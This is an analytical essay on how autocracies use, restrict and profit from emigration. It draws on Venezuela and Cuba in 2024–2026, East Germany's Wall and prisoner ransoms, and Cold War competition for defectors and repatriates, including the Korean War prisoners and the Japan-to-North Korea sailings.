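Oil supplied more than 90% of Venezuela's export earnings when its price collapsed in 2014. After years of mismanagement, the economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and prices rose so fast that wages became almost worthless. By 2024 about 7.9 million Venezuelans were living abroad, mostly in Colombia, Peru and other Latin American countries.

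President Nicolás Maduro had fiscal reasons not to mind people leaving Venezuela. The families who left had paid little tax compared with what oil had once brought in, and they no longer needed the government's subsidised food boxes. In 2018 he mocked emigrants for cleaning toilets abroad, but he also told them to come home and offered some of them free flights.

Many of the people who left had opposed Maduro. Venezuelans held large protests in 2014, 2017 and 2019, and more than a hundred people died during the 2017 protests. Afterwards much of the opposition's leadership was in exile, and demonstrations became smaller. Emigration probably contributed, but so did prison, fear and the opposition's failure to remove Maduro in 2019.

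The July 2024 election is a better measure, because emigrants could have voted in it. By common estimates, between 3.5 and 5 million Venezuelans abroad were old enough to vote, but only about 69,000 of them, at most 2%, were able to. Officials demanded proof of legal residence in the host country, which many emigrants lacked. Some consulates opened registration late or barely at all, and Venezuela had no working consulates in the United States.

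The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 52% of the vote but never published the results from individual polling stations. Opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines. These showed about 7.3 million votes for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, and 3.3 million for Maduro. By those tallies, another four million of González's voters would have had to leave before the election for Maduro to tie.

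So emigration and the limits on voting abroad reduced the opposition's vote, but not by enough for Maduro to win. They may even have lost Maduro some support, since the opposition leader María Corina Machado promised to reunite divided families. Maduro stayed in office by force. About two dozen people died in the protests after the vote, and the government said it had arrested more than 2,000. González also faced arrest and left for Spain in September.

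### Where the two countries stand

American forces captured Maduro in Caracas in January 2026 and took him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. On 29 October she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). Asked whether she would stand, she said she did not know (Mann, 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*). Maduro's fall is not evidence that emigration weakens a ruler, because American forces removed him. The promise of elections also came under American pressure.

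Cuba had relied on cheap Venezuelan oil since 2000. The United States has blockaded its fuel supplies since January, and Wiredesk's *Cuba's Díaz-Canel says dialogue with US is stalled, denies island near collapse* (2026) reports that the economy has shrunk by more than 15% since 2020. In June the Cuban government approved 176 economic reforms. In late November Miguel Díaz-Canel was still president and the blockade was still in force, according to Cubadebate's *El Congreso tiene la oportunidad de aliviar las duras condiciones* (2026). Vasquez's *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (2026) says that talks with Washington had stalled over an American demand for his removal.

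The blockade makes it hard to use this year's Cuban politics to learn much about emigration. It has worsened the blackouts that people are protesting, and it gave the government an urgent reason to seek new sources of money.

### Income from people who have gone

One of those sources is the emigrants, who send remittances to relatives at home. The Cuban state collects part of this money when the relatives spend it in state shops that charge high prices in foreign currency. The Havana Consulting Group, an American firm, estimated that Cuba received $3.7 billion in cash remittances in 2019. More than 600,000 Cubans living abroad also visited that year and spent money there.

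Governments can charge for documents too. Until 2013, Cubans had to buy an exit permit for about $150 to travel abroad. Until 2023, Cubans living abroad had to pay to extend their passports every two years. A Venezuelan passport cost about $200 in 2024, when the monthly minimum wage was worth less than $4.

This income changes the game between a citizen and a government. In the original version, a government that ignores a citizen's protest and lets her leave keeps only what it took, worth 1. Suppose she will send money home and the government's share of it is worth R. It then gets 1 + R if she leaves and L if it gives way and she stays, so it gives way only if

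L > 1 + R.

With L = 1.3 and no remittances, the government gives back what it took, because 1.3 is more than the 1 it would get if she left. If it expects R to be 0.5, it ignores her, because letting her leave brings it 1.5. Her threat to leave no longer works, even though she is as useful at home as before. If R is greater than L, the government would rather she left than stayed quietly and accepted her loss.

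Cuba's recent legal changes fit this reasoning. The government once confiscated emigrants' homes, but the migration law that took effect on 1 November 2026 expressly protects their property. It also ends the 24-month limit on time spent abroad, according to Cuba.cu's *Entró en vigor el nuevo marco legal sobre migración, extranjería y ciudadanía* (2026). The head of the migration service says in Cuba.cu's *Nuevo marco migratorio en Cuba* (2026) that emigrants may now visit for as long as they like. Diario de Cuba's *Díaz-Canel sale a vender las reformas en barrios de La Habana* (2026) reports that in July Díaz-Canel told local officials to prepare for business with emigrants.

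Cuba's new migration law is the first to explicitly let officials refuse entry even to Cuban citizens, according to *New Cuban Migration Law* (Cruz, 2026). The government can therefore accept money from emigrants and still keep them out.

Remittances also depend on having someone at home to support. Since 2021 many Cubans have sold their houses and left as whole families. The Havana Consulting Group estimated remittances at only about $2 billion in 2023, although far more Cubans were living abroad than in 2019. American sanctions on the companies that handled transfers and a shift towards sending food and other goods also explain some of the fall.

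### Whether remittances keep rulers in power

The political scientist Faisal Ahmed argued in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012) that remittances help autocrats. When a family can pay for food and medicine with money from abroad, the government can spend less on that family and more on the people who keep it in power. Ahmed studied 97 countries between 1975 and 2004 and found that autocratic governments that received more aid and remittances were less likely to fall.

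That might only mean that people send more money to stable countries. Ahmed therefore looked for changes in the money that were unrelated to politics in the receiving country. When the oil price rises, the rich Gulf states give more aid to poor Muslim countries without oil, and migrants working in the Gulf send more home. Ahmed found that this extra money also helped autocrats stay in power. But a high oil price increases both aid, which goes to governments, and remittances, which go to families, so the test cannot clearly separate their effects.

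Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright reached the opposite conclusion in *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018). Comparing autocracies over time, they found more protest against the government where remittances were higher. In surveys from eight African countries under non-democratic rule, they found that people who received remittances were more likely to protest than people who did not, if they lived in areas that favoured the opposition. They found no such difference in areas that supported the government.

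Their explanation is that money from abroad pays for political activity and makes people less dependent on official favours. The comparison within opposition areas holds much of the local politics constant, but families that receive remittances may still differ from their neighbours. An ambitious household, for example, might be more likely both to send a son abroad and to join a protest.

Remittances could help the ruler in some places and the opposition in others. They help a ruler more if the ruler can collect much of the money and has supporters who do not need state handouts. The opposition benefits more when its supporters receive the money directly and would otherwise depend on the state for food. In Cuba the state sells many of the imported goods that remittances buy, so it has probably gained more than a government that leaves such trade to private shops.

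### Whom autocrats let out, and who wants to go

Autocracies differ widely in how freely they let people leave. Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, tried to explain this with half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. They used geography and social and economic conditions to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each country and where they would go, rather than start from actual emigration, which depends partly on the policy they wanted to explain.

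One study found that autocracies lasted longer and allowed freer emigration when they could expect many people to leave for economic reasons. When emigrants went disproportionately to democracies, their home countries were more likely to become democratic, and rulers restricted emigration more. The comparison of Moldovan emigrants in Western Europe and Russia is consistent with the finding that emigration to democracies makes democratization more likely.

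Cuba fits this pattern fairly well. Most of its emigrants have gone to the United States, and the government required exit permits until 2013, except when it suddenly opened the way out. Venezuela fits less well. Its emigrants went mainly to Latin American democracies, yet Maduro did little to stop them from leaving.

The safety valve would be especially useful to autocrats if the people who left were the ones who most wanted democracy. In his Foreign Affairs essay *How Migration Helps Authoritarians* (2026, carried by QOSHE), the political scientist Justin Gest studied more than two decades of migration trends in 149 countries and found that people who wish to emigrate tend to hold more democratic values than those who stay. Would-be migrants from non-democratic states were also younger and better educated than their compatriots, and they strongly preferred democracies when choosing between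 equally prosperous countries. In *The Democratic Drain* (2026), Gest argues that opposition movements lose voters, organisers and donors as such people leave.

The measured difference in values between would-be emigrants and other people can be small. *Does Immigration Lead to 'Democratic Drain' and Illiberalism in Native Countries?*, a review of Gest's book in The UnPopulist, quotes his figures for Eastern Europe, where would-be emigrants scored 0.41 and other people 0.44 on a scale where higher scores mean less liberal values. If would-be emigrants made up a quarter of the population and all of them left, the national average would rise from about 0.433 to 0.44. A change that small would rarely decide an election, so any serious damage probably comes from losing organisers and donors.

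The review adds that Gest surveyed mostly people who were thinking of leaving, many of whom may never go. People may also leave because democracy is already failing, rather than cause it to fail by leaving. Hungarians could move freely around the European Union, yet Hungary's opposition won the 2026 election overwhelmingly. In Syria, rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024 after at least a quarter of the population had left during the civil war. A large exodus therefore does not guarantee that a ruler will survive, though neither case rules out a smaller effect.

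### What the departures cost the rulers

Emigration removes useful people as well as troublesome ones. Cuba had about 106,000 doctors in 2021 and 75,000 in 2023, according to official figures. The government hires doctors out to other governments for billions of dollars a year, so each one who emigrates can reduce its income as well as the care available to Cuban patients. It requires doctors to get permission to travel and bars those who desert a mission abroad from returning for eight years.

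Venezuela's government could do without most people's taxes, but it needed oil workers. After a strike in 2002 and 2003, Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, fired about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. Many of its engineers emigrated, and some helped increase oil production in Colombia. Venezuela's output later collapsed, mainly because of a lack of investment and then American sanctions, but the loss of experienced staff made the collapse harder to reverse.

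Cuba has also aged quickly. According to official figures reported by Diario de Cuba, the working-age population fell by 1.26 million in five years, and 26.7% of residents are now 60 or older. Twice as many people died as were born in 2025. A senior statistics official says the population could fall to 5.6 million by 2100, according to Diario de Cuba's *Cuba podría tener menos de seis millones de habitantes en 2100* (2026). The exodus has removed many young critics of the government, but fewer workers remain to support pensioners.

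Emigrants can also influence the country that takes them in. Cuban exiles in Florida became well-organised voters and donors, and their lobbying helped pass American laws in 1992 and 1996 that tightened the embargo on Cuba. Marco Rubio, now the American secretary of state, began his career in Miami politics. His parents left Cuba in 1956, before Castro took power, but many of the voters he won over came later. Wiredesk reports that Rubio has promised to cut off every possible escape route for Cuba's government. On 5 November the United States announced new sanctions on oil shipping, electronics and technology services, according to *OFAC de EE.UU. emite nuevo paquete de sanciones ilegales contra Cuba* (Extremera, 2026).

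## East Germany closed, sold and finally lost control of exit

East Germany, the Communist state founded in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1949, spent most of its forty years deciding person by person who could leave, whereas Cuba's government let discontented people go in sudden waves. West Germany was an unusually good place for East Germans to go because it was richer and freer, had the same language, and treated them as citizens from the day they arrived.

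### The losses before the Wall

At first the East German government did little to stop people from leaving and was glad to lose those it considered fascists. But it soon lost many people it wanted to keep. About 2.7 million had left by August 1961, equal to roughly 15% of the 1949 population, and around half of them were under 25. West German officials counted more than 3,000 doctors and 17,000 engineers and technicians among those who arrived between 1954 and 1961.

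East Germany made unauthorised emigration illegal in 1952 and fortified its border with West Germany, but people could still take a train from East Berlin to West Berlin. Planners warned that these departures endangered the country's industrial plans. In August 1961 the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, closed the last gap with the Berlin Wall, after persuading the Soviet Union to support him. Departures fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year. Hundreds of people died trying to cross the border after that, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution.

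In the game between a citizen and a government, a wall pushes E, the value of leaving, below zero. If L, the value to the government of the citizen staying, is 3, the wall raises the government's payoff from 3 to 4. If L is 0.4, the payoff rises from 1 to 1.4, and if L is −0.5, it falls from 1 to 0.5. A wall is therefore worth having whenever L is above zero, before counting the cost of building and guarding it. The Berlin Wall is good evidence that the government wanted most of its people to stay, but it is not good evidence that L was above 1, which is how Clark and colleagues define a dependent government.

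The Wall also had a political use. Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that Eastern European governments could not have suppressed opposition effectively without banning exit. A critic who can leave has less to fear, as did the Swedish worker with a brother in Minnesota. But in Gehlbach's model, as in Schoppa's argument, people who can't leave also have more reason to organise. East Germany's rulers could accept that risk because protest was so dangerous. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising there in 1953.

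### A price for each prisoner

Two years after building the Wall, the government began to sell permission to cross it. In late 1963 it released eight prisoners for 40,000 West German marks each, paid in cash, according to Raschka's *Freikauf politischer Haeftlinge 1963 1989* (2003). The following year it released 888, according to the documentary company Hoferichter & Jacobs. West Germany later paid in goods. From 1977 the standard price was 96,000 marks, but prisoners with a long sentence or a good education could cost much more.

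Raschka puts the total at 3.4 billion marks for 32,000 political prisoners, while the Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* counts 33,755 prisoners. At the standard price of 96,000 marks, 32,000 prisoners would have cost about 3.1 billion, and the early ones cost far less than 96,000 each. Either many others cost well above the standard price or the total includes payments for people who weren't prisoners. West Germany also paid for some East Germans to join their families. Writers often repeat a figure of 250,000 for this group, but by another estimate only about 5% of authorised departures involved a ransom, which would cover little more than the prisoners.

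The historian Jan Philipp Wölbern, quoted by the Goethe-Institut, calls the trade an open secret and thinks East Germany proposed it because it was short of Western currency. Selling a prisoner made financial sense whenever the price was higher than L, and the higher price for educated people reflected their greater value at home. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi secret police, told his colleagues "I have to think economically for our country" and complained that political prisoners were eating the state's food.

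As later in Belarus, the trade gave the government a reason to have prisoners. East Germany imprisoned about 110,000 people for political offences between 1960 and 1989, and West Germany paid for the release of roughly three in ten of them. This does not prove that the police arrested people for the money, because between 40% and 75% of these prisoners faced charges that included trying to emigrate, which the government had good reason to punish even if nobody paid.

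But the sales made the punishment less frightening. Someone caught at the border could hope that West Germany would pay for their release to the West after a year or two in prison. Raschka reports that in February 1987 the head of the Stasi department that investigated political offences admitted that the ransoms had largely destroyed prison's deterrent effect. Romania ran a similar trade, taking money from West Germany for ethnic Germans and from Israel for Jews.

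### Who got permission to leave

Most people who left legally left without a ransom. Between 1962 and 1988, an average of about 25,000 people a year received permission to leave. Pensioners and disabled people could usually go. In 1976 the interior minister privately recommended also releasing hostile people who kept applying, and a secret order allowed this the next year.

Three political scientists tested whether officials followed this policy. Critics of a government are often common among its emigrants, but that may only mean that critics are keener to leave, so the researchers needed to see refusals as well as approvals. They drew 600 files at random from nearly 28,000 in a Berlin archive, and 540 of the 600 were applications to emigrate that were open at some point in the 1980s. Their assistants read more than 20,000 pages and recorded what the state knew about each applicant. Applicants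 counted as active opponents if they had, for example, protested, joined an opposition group, contacted a Western politician or journalist, or left a job or the party for political reasons.

Officials approved 29% of first applications. With age, sex, occupation and the length of the file held constant, active opposition raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, or by roughly half. The most threatening kinds of opposition raised it by about 20 points. The effect was nearly three times as large among people making at least their fourth application.

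A policy of releasing opponents could easily create more opponents, since anyone who wanted to leave would have a reason to protest. The researchers think the state limited this by making applicants suffer first. Officials put them under surveillance, and employers dismissed them or moved them to manual work. Active opponents were about 15 percentage points more likely than other applicants to face surveillance or prison. Applicants who persisted had shown that neither threats nor offers of a better flat would quiet them, and the state let many of them leave.

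Officials also considered what each person was worth to the economy. Applicants over 60 had a better than 60% chance of approval, compared with about 25% for younger people. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed. In some files, officials refused to let medical staff leave because patients would suffer. When a pensioner left, West Germany took over her support. So among people behind the same Wall, L was probably negative for a retired critic and high for a surgeon.

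The files cover only East Berlin, and education made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for occupation. Some of the opponents may have protested only because they had heard that it helped. This evidence is still much stronger than a list of famous exiles, because it includes the people the state refused.

### The wave of 1984

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered it two loans of a billion marks each on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to make concessions. That September the East German government published rules that let people with relatives abroad apply to leave, and applicants cited even very distant cousins. First applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and over two years about 65,200 more people left than would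 have left at the earlier rate.

The government hoped to be rid of its troublemakers and then return to normal. A later study used the state's own crime database to test whether this worked. It compared East German counties that lost more than the median share of their people in 1984 with those that lost less, and measured how the gap in crime between them changed after the wave. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between counties and of changes that affected the whole country equally. The table shows the estimated effect of high emigration, compared with average crime before the wave.

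| Type of crime | 1985 | All years studied after the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime, such as theft | −5.7% | −9.2% |
| Illegal border crossing | about −15% | more than +200% |
| Other political crime | −12.7% | no clear change |

The study proposes two mechanisms. The first is screening. The application process identified the people most willing to defy the state, and crime fell when they left. The second is demand, which took longer to appear. Emigrants gave the people they left behind contacts in the West and showed them that defiance could work. From 1987, border crimes and petitions about exit visas rose sharply in the high-emigration counties. An internal government report had estimated that each person allowed out produced one or two new applicants, a rate at which the government could never clear the queue by granting permission.

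The evidence for demand is stronger than the evidence for screening. The fall in ordinary crime disappears when the study measures crime per resident, so it may partly reflect a smaller population. The rise in border crime remains, and stricter policing probably does not explain it, because successful illegal crossings increased too. The government chose whom to release, so emigration was not random, but the two groups of counties had shown similar trends in ordinary and border crime before 1984.

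### Flight and protest in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria, and in September it officially let East Germans through. Thousands who had gone to Hungary on holiday did not come home. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. Protest grew in East Germany, although by Hirschman's original theory the departures should have weakened it, as the removal of dissidents had for decades. Hirschman (1993) concluded in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that exit and voice had worked together to bring down the government.

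The essay *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* reproduces passages in which Hirschman followed the change through what the crowds shouted. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate gathered after Monday prayers at the church of St Nicholas and chanted "We want out". On 4 September one person shouted back, "I'm staying here." A week later a group was chanting "We're staying here", which was a promise to some and a threat to others. The two groups were rivals for a while, then joined under the slogan "We are the people".

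In Dresden, a crowd went from trying to leave the country to forming a delegation in five days. Early in October, people hoping to leave filled the area around the railway station. The police cleared it brutally, and riots followed. On 8 October protesters sat down in a nearby square, and a young priest persuaded a police officer to let them choose representatives.

Hirschman thought the flight encouraged protest partly because it suggested that a state unable to stop people from leaving might also be unable to stop them from marching. The departures also upset people who were attached to the country and had put up with its government. They saw friends and colleagues leave, while Erich Honecker, the party leader, said he would not shed a tear for those who had gone.

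Gehlbach uses his model to show why this needs explaining. Let the total benefit from people staying be 1. Let *a* be what people would have if they left, and *b* what the leaders would have without them. People organise if

cost of organising < (1 − *a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

The right-hand side is the people's half of what both sides gain by avoiding exit. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3 and organising costs 0.25. The right-hand side is then 0.2, which is less than the cost, so people stay silent. If Hungary's open border raises *a* to 0.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 and people have even less reason to organise. Something else must therefore have changed for them to protest. Suppose organising now costs only 0.15 because people no longer expect Soviet tanks, and *b* falls to 0.1 because the departures alarm the leaders. The right-hand side is 0.2 again, which is now more than the cost, so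 people take to the streets.

Both changes are plausible. Günter Schabowski, a member of the party leadership, later described the exodus as tormenting. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that mass flight gave scattered people something to rally around. But in earlier work with Kim, which Gehlbach cites, he found that protest rose with emigration only up to a point. Places that lost the most people had less protest, probably because too few potential organisers were left.

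### Whether the government had needed its people

Clark and colleagues take the government's decision to open the Wall as proof that it had depended on its people for decades. In their view, L was above 1 throughout, but nobody could see this while E was below zero.

The opening of the Wall is weaker evidence than it seems. On 9 November the leaders meant to make people apply for a passport before travelling, which they expected to be slow. Schabowski mistakenly told reporters that the new rules applied at once, and huge crowds went to the crossings. At one of them, officers had orders to let the most aggressive people out with a stamp that would stop them from coming back. This was the old policy of getting rid of opponents, and it failed because too many people were at the gate. A government can also give way because resisting protest has become too damaging, whatever the value of L.

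The government's earlier actions are better evidence that it depended on its residents. Money explains much of what it did. It built the Wall when it was losing young workers, refused to release doctors and charged more for educated prisoners. But its need for money sometimes led it to let people go, as with the ransoms and the loans of 1983. Emigration also did not cause most of its financial trouble. The *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* (2014), from a book by the historian Patrick Major, says that East Germany owed 49 billion marks in Western currency by 1989, largely from subsidising things like bread and bus fares. Some tens of thousands of people had left by early October, out of about 16 million, and their loss could not have ruined the economy in a few weeks.

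The losses could damage its legitimacy that quickly because East Germany had little reason to exist apart from West Germany except its claim to be the better society, whereas Poland would have remained a nation without communism. Everyone who moved west was evidence against that claim, and Western governments gladly publicised the departures. This helps explain why the government preferred emigrants to leave quietly and kept the prisoner trade secret. It could do without almost any particular critic or pensioner, but it could not survive a large and public exodus. L for a whole population can therefore be high even when L for many of its members is negative.

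The withdrawal of Soviet support is a rival explanation, and probably the more important one for the government's fall. East Germany had faced mass protest in 1953 and mass flight in 1961, and survived both with Soviet help. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save it. He also did not stop Hungary from opening its border, so Soviet restraint made both flight and protest easier. Communist governments in Poland and Czechoslovakia lost power the same year without mass flight first. The *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* similarly says that Soviet restraint affected every country in the bloc, and that its western border set East Germany apart.

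Soviet support may also have kept L low, because a government backed by a foreign army needs less political support from its own people. East Germany's rulers had needed their people's labour since the 1950s, but may not have needed their consent until 1989, when the Soviet Union would no longer keep the government in office.

By then they had little left to offer. People continued to move west after the Wall opened, and the government brought the first free election forward from May to March 1990 to prevent a collapse. Voters chose the parties that promised the fastest union with West Germany, and East Germany ceased to exist that October.

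## Cold War states competed for defectors

East Germany's rulers had reason to fear losing even people whose work they did not need, because each departure suggested that life was better in the West. Western governments found these departures useful for the same reason. From the late 1940s, the United States, the Soviet Union and some of their allies sought out defectors whose arrival seemed to show that the receiving country's system was better.

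Library Journal's *Defectors*, a review of a 2023 book by the historian Erik Scott, describes "defector" as a political label from the years after the Second World War. A sailor who jumped ship in New York might have been escaping a debt or a bad marriage, but newspapers reported that he had chosen freedom. In the University of Kansas article *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023), Scott explains that observers saw any such departure as a political choice, although the motives were often complicated and contradictory.

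Defecting was most persuasive when it was dangerous. The Soviet Union made unauthorised departure a crime, which kept most people in but made each person who got out a better witness against it. In August 1948 Oksana Kasenkina, a teacher at the Soviet school in New York, jumped from a third-floor window of the Soviet consulate and survived. The quarrel over her led both countries to close consulates. She appears in Susan Carruthers's *Cold War Captives*, which its publisher, University of California Press, describes as a history of how disputes over prisoners and defectors shaped American popular culture.

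### Prisoners who refused to go home

Armistice talks in the Korean War began in July 1951, and by the following spring the two sides had settled almost everything except the exchange of prisoners. The Geneva Convention of 1949 requires each side to send prisoners home without delay once the fighting stops. In January 1952 the United States proposed that prisoners should choose whether to return. The Western Allies had forced Soviet prisoners to go home after 1945, many of them to labour camps, and President Truman did not want to repeat this. American officials also saw the propaganda value of Chinese soldiers who would not return to Mao's China.

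American negotiators had led China and North Korea to expect about 116,000 people back. After interviewers questioned the prisoners in April 1952, the figure fell to 70,000. Both governments refused to accept it, and the war went on for fifteen more months, mainly over this question. Thousands of American soldiers died in that time, and many more Koreans and Chinese.

The Korean armistice of July 1953 put the remaining prisoners who refused to go home in the custody of Indian troops for several months, while officials from the prisoners' own side tried to persuade them to return.

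| Prisoners | Refused to go home | What most of them did | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14,704 | About 14,200 went to Taiwan | 440 |
| North Koreans | 7,900 | About 7,600 stayed in South Korea | 188 |
| South Koreans | 335 | 325 stayed in North Korea | 8 |
| Americans | 23 | 21 went to China | 2 |
| British | 1 | He went to China | 0 |

The table leaves out about 27,000 Korean prisoners whom South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, released from the camps in June 1953 to keep them from being sent north.

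About two-thirds of the Chinese prisoners taken in the Korean War went to Taiwan, but this is poor evidence of what the men preferred. Anti-communist prisoners ran many of the Chinese compounds, with American consent. They tattooed slogans on other men and beat or killed some who wanted to go home. Admiral Turner Joy, the chief American negotiator, noted in his diary that two interpreters thought most of the Chinese were too frightened to say what they wanted. Taiwan's government put most of the men who went there into its army.

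The United States and China each honoured soldiers who defected from the other side but punished their own for the same choice. The 21 Americans who went to China caused far more alarm at home than their number would suggest. Many Americans concluded that the men's captors had brainwashed them, and Carruthers gives this panic a chapter, according to the ECU Libraries catalogue. The two who changed their minds came home to courts martial and long prison sentences. China welcomed the Americans but treated thousands of its own returned prisoners as suspected traitors for decades.

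### A budget for people who escaped

The Psychological Strategy Board's *Psychological Operations Plan for Soviet Orbit Escapees Phase A* (December 1951) became the basis of the American Escapee Program. It covered people who had fled to Western Europe from the Soviet Union and its European allies, but not East Germans. The refugee camps were overcrowded and short of money, and morale was low. The planners reasoned that nobody else would defect until the West could show it was "a desirable place to which to flee".

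Truman approved the escapee programme for "qualified people" in a March 1952 letter (Truman Library, 1952). Its planners expected to deal with 18,000 escapees that year (12,000 already waiting from previous years and 6,000 new ones). The budget was $7.2 million, or $400 per escapee, with $3.5 million for transport, $2.7 million for care and $1 million for administration. Congress had already authorised far more, $100 million, under the Kersten Amendment, but mainly to train escapees as soldiers. *Program for Exploitation and Utilization of Escapees*, a military memorandum by Hopkins (1952), described a three-year plan to form units from selected escapees. The units were never formed, partly because European allies objected.

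US planners knew that countries would compete for some escapees and avoid others. About 400 people a year were too old, too ill or too suspect for any country to accept, and the Psychological Strategy Board called their treatment "entirely inadequate". It wanted special arrangements even for criminals, to avoid bad publicity. The wish to look attractive therefore gave officials a reason to help people no country had a use for, but they gave most of their attention to useful escapees. In its *Terms of Reference for Phase B of Psychological Operations Plan* (1952), the board aimed to strengthen the United States by "selective acquisition, and utilization" of people from the Soviet bloc. An Associated Press investigation, summarised in History News Network's *US Cold War Resettlement Program Used for Propaganda, Spying*, found that officials screened escapees for intelligence and propaganda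 value and secretly offered some of them money to go back and spy.

Few escapees got into the United States at first. A 1950 law let the army enlist 12,500 foreigners, but of the 4,000 escapees who had applied, it took only 113 in 1951. A separate law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year regardless of the immigration rules. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Defectors*, Scott shows that American officials encouraged millions of displaced Soviet citizens in Germany to seek asylum but made sure the United States admitted only a select few, mostly with military or scientific backgrounds.

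Hungary tested this policy on a larger scale. Soviet troops crushed a revolution there in November 1956, and about 200,000 people fled, most to Austria. American broadcasts had encouraged the rebels, but the United States had not fought for them, so it was under some pressure to help. The law allowed in only 865 Hungarian immigrants a year. President Eisenhower exceeded this limit by using parole, an emergency power to admit people without immigrant visas, and about 38,000 Hungarians eventually came.

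By the spring of 1957 Congress was losing patience and the administration was winding down the programme, although tens of thousands of Hungarians were still in camps in Austria and Yugoslavia. The first few thousand refugees had already served the political purpose of discrediting the Soviet Union. Helping all 200,000 at the Escapee Program's $400 a head would have cost $80 million, and the last of them would have done almost no further damage to the Soviet Union's reputation.

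People fleeing non-Communist governments had much less chance of being admitted. Between 1956 and 1968 the United States admitted more than 230,000 refugees, and all but about a thousand came from Communist countries.

### Moscow asks its emigrants to come back

In 1955 the Soviet Union set up a Committee for Return to the Homeland in East Berlin to persuade Soviet citizens who had stayed in the West after the war to come back. The committee sent them newspapers, broadcasts and letters from relatives, and promised them work and housing. That September the government pardoned most people who had collaborated with the German occupiers, including those living abroad.

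A displaced person who had spent ten years in a camp in Bavaria could be a good witness for Moscow, since he had seen capitalism and wanted to go home. So the Soviet campaign to bring emigrants back worked best on people whom Western governments had neglected. Only a small fraction of the roughly half a million Soviet emigrants in the West seem to have accepted the offer, but the campaign worried American officials. In 1956, a private commission led by William Donovan, who had run American intelligence during the war, called for more help for refugees still in the camps. The rivalry between the two states did give those refugees some bargaining power.

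The American and Soviet governments both made great efforts over a few individuals. Taiwan seized the Soviet tanker Tuapse in 1954, and the United States later gave asylum to nine of the ship's sailors. In April 1956 five of them flew back to Moscow after visits from Soviet officials. Washington said the officials had pressured the sailors, and had two of the officials sent home. The sailors' return counted in the Soviet Union's favor only if they had gone freely.

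### From Japan to North Korea

The largest movement of this kind to a Communist country began in Japan, where about 600,000 Koreans were living in the 1950s. Most came from families in the south of Korea who had moved to Japan, or whom Japan had brought there by force, while it ruled the peninsula. Japan withdrew their nationality when the Allied occupation ended in 1952, and many could find no regular work. According to Ryang's *Japan, North Korea, and the Biopolitics of Repatriation* (2023), 23.2% of Koreans in Japan received basic poor relief in 1954, compared with 2.1% of Japanese people.

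Between December 1959 and July 1984, 93,340 people sailed from the port of Niigata to North Korea, including about 6,800 Japanese citizens. Governments called it repatriation, although most emigrants had no roots in the north. For a long time the usual account was that Koreans in Japan had asked to go, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had welcomed them in 1958, and Japan had agreed on humanitarian grounds. In *Exodus to North Korea Revisited*, the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki (2011) used the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross and newly opened Japanese files to show that Japanese officials had started planning a mass departure years earlier.

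In December 1955 Japan's foreign ministry drafted a plan to send Koreans in Japan to North Korea, "impoverished people only". A month later Masutaro Inoue, an official of the Japanese Red Cross, travelled to Pyongyang to argue for a mass repatriation. He told the Red Cross in Geneva that at least 60,000 people should go. The North Koreans thought that fewer than 1,000 wanted to come, and preferred to discuss jobs, schools and welfare for Koreans who stayed in Japan. In October 1956 Inoue wrote that it was in Japan's interest "to get rid of these troublesome Koreans", whose relief cost 2.4 billion yen a year. The president of the Japanese Red Cross told the Red Cross in Geneva that the government fully agreed with Inoue's report.

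About 117,000 Koreans were on relief in early 1956, so by Inoue's figure each cost about 20,500 yen a year, or $57 at the exchange rate of the time. Sending away 60,000 of them would have saved 1.2 billion yen. Ryang cites welfare ministry spending of 239 million yen in 1956, or only about 2,000 yen per recipient. The two figures would roughly agree if Ryang's covered a single month.

Japan also made staying less attractive to Koreans. In 1956 the welfare ministry cut or stopped payments to more than half of those on relief, and in 1959 the government excluded foreigners from its new national welfare system. Like Lansdowne's agent at Kenmare, Japanese officials offered passage to people who had little reason to stay.

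In mid-1958, Kim Il Sung changed his mind and decided to accept large numbers of Koreans from Japan. He told a Soviet diplomat that two or three years earlier North Korea had been too poor to house and employ so many people. Morris-Suzuki (2007), in *The Forgotten Victims of the North Korean Crisis*, thinks he wanted skilled workers and a propaganda success that might also damage Japan's relations with South Korea and the United States. Time's *No Place Like Home*, a report on the first sailing, called North Korea "manpower hungry". But the historian Park Jung Jin, whose work Ryang discusses, considers labour only part of the reason and gives more weight to North Korea's wish for ties with Japan. The legitimacy motive appears in the East German embassy's *Memorandum on a Consultation about Repatriation of Koreans Living in Japan* (1970). A North Korean Red Cross official told an East German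 diplomat that the emigrants were leaving a capitalist country for a socialist one, "and therefore they prove the superiority of the DPRK [North Korea]".

North Korea promised Koreans in Japan housing, food, work and free schooling if they moved there. Chongryun, the organisation of its supporters in Japan, advertised the country as a paradise on earth, and Japanese newspapers of both left and right agreed. The United States was paying to resettle people who fled communism, but it let the ships to North Korea sail because it was renegotiating its security treaty with Japan and didn't want to obstruct a popular policy.

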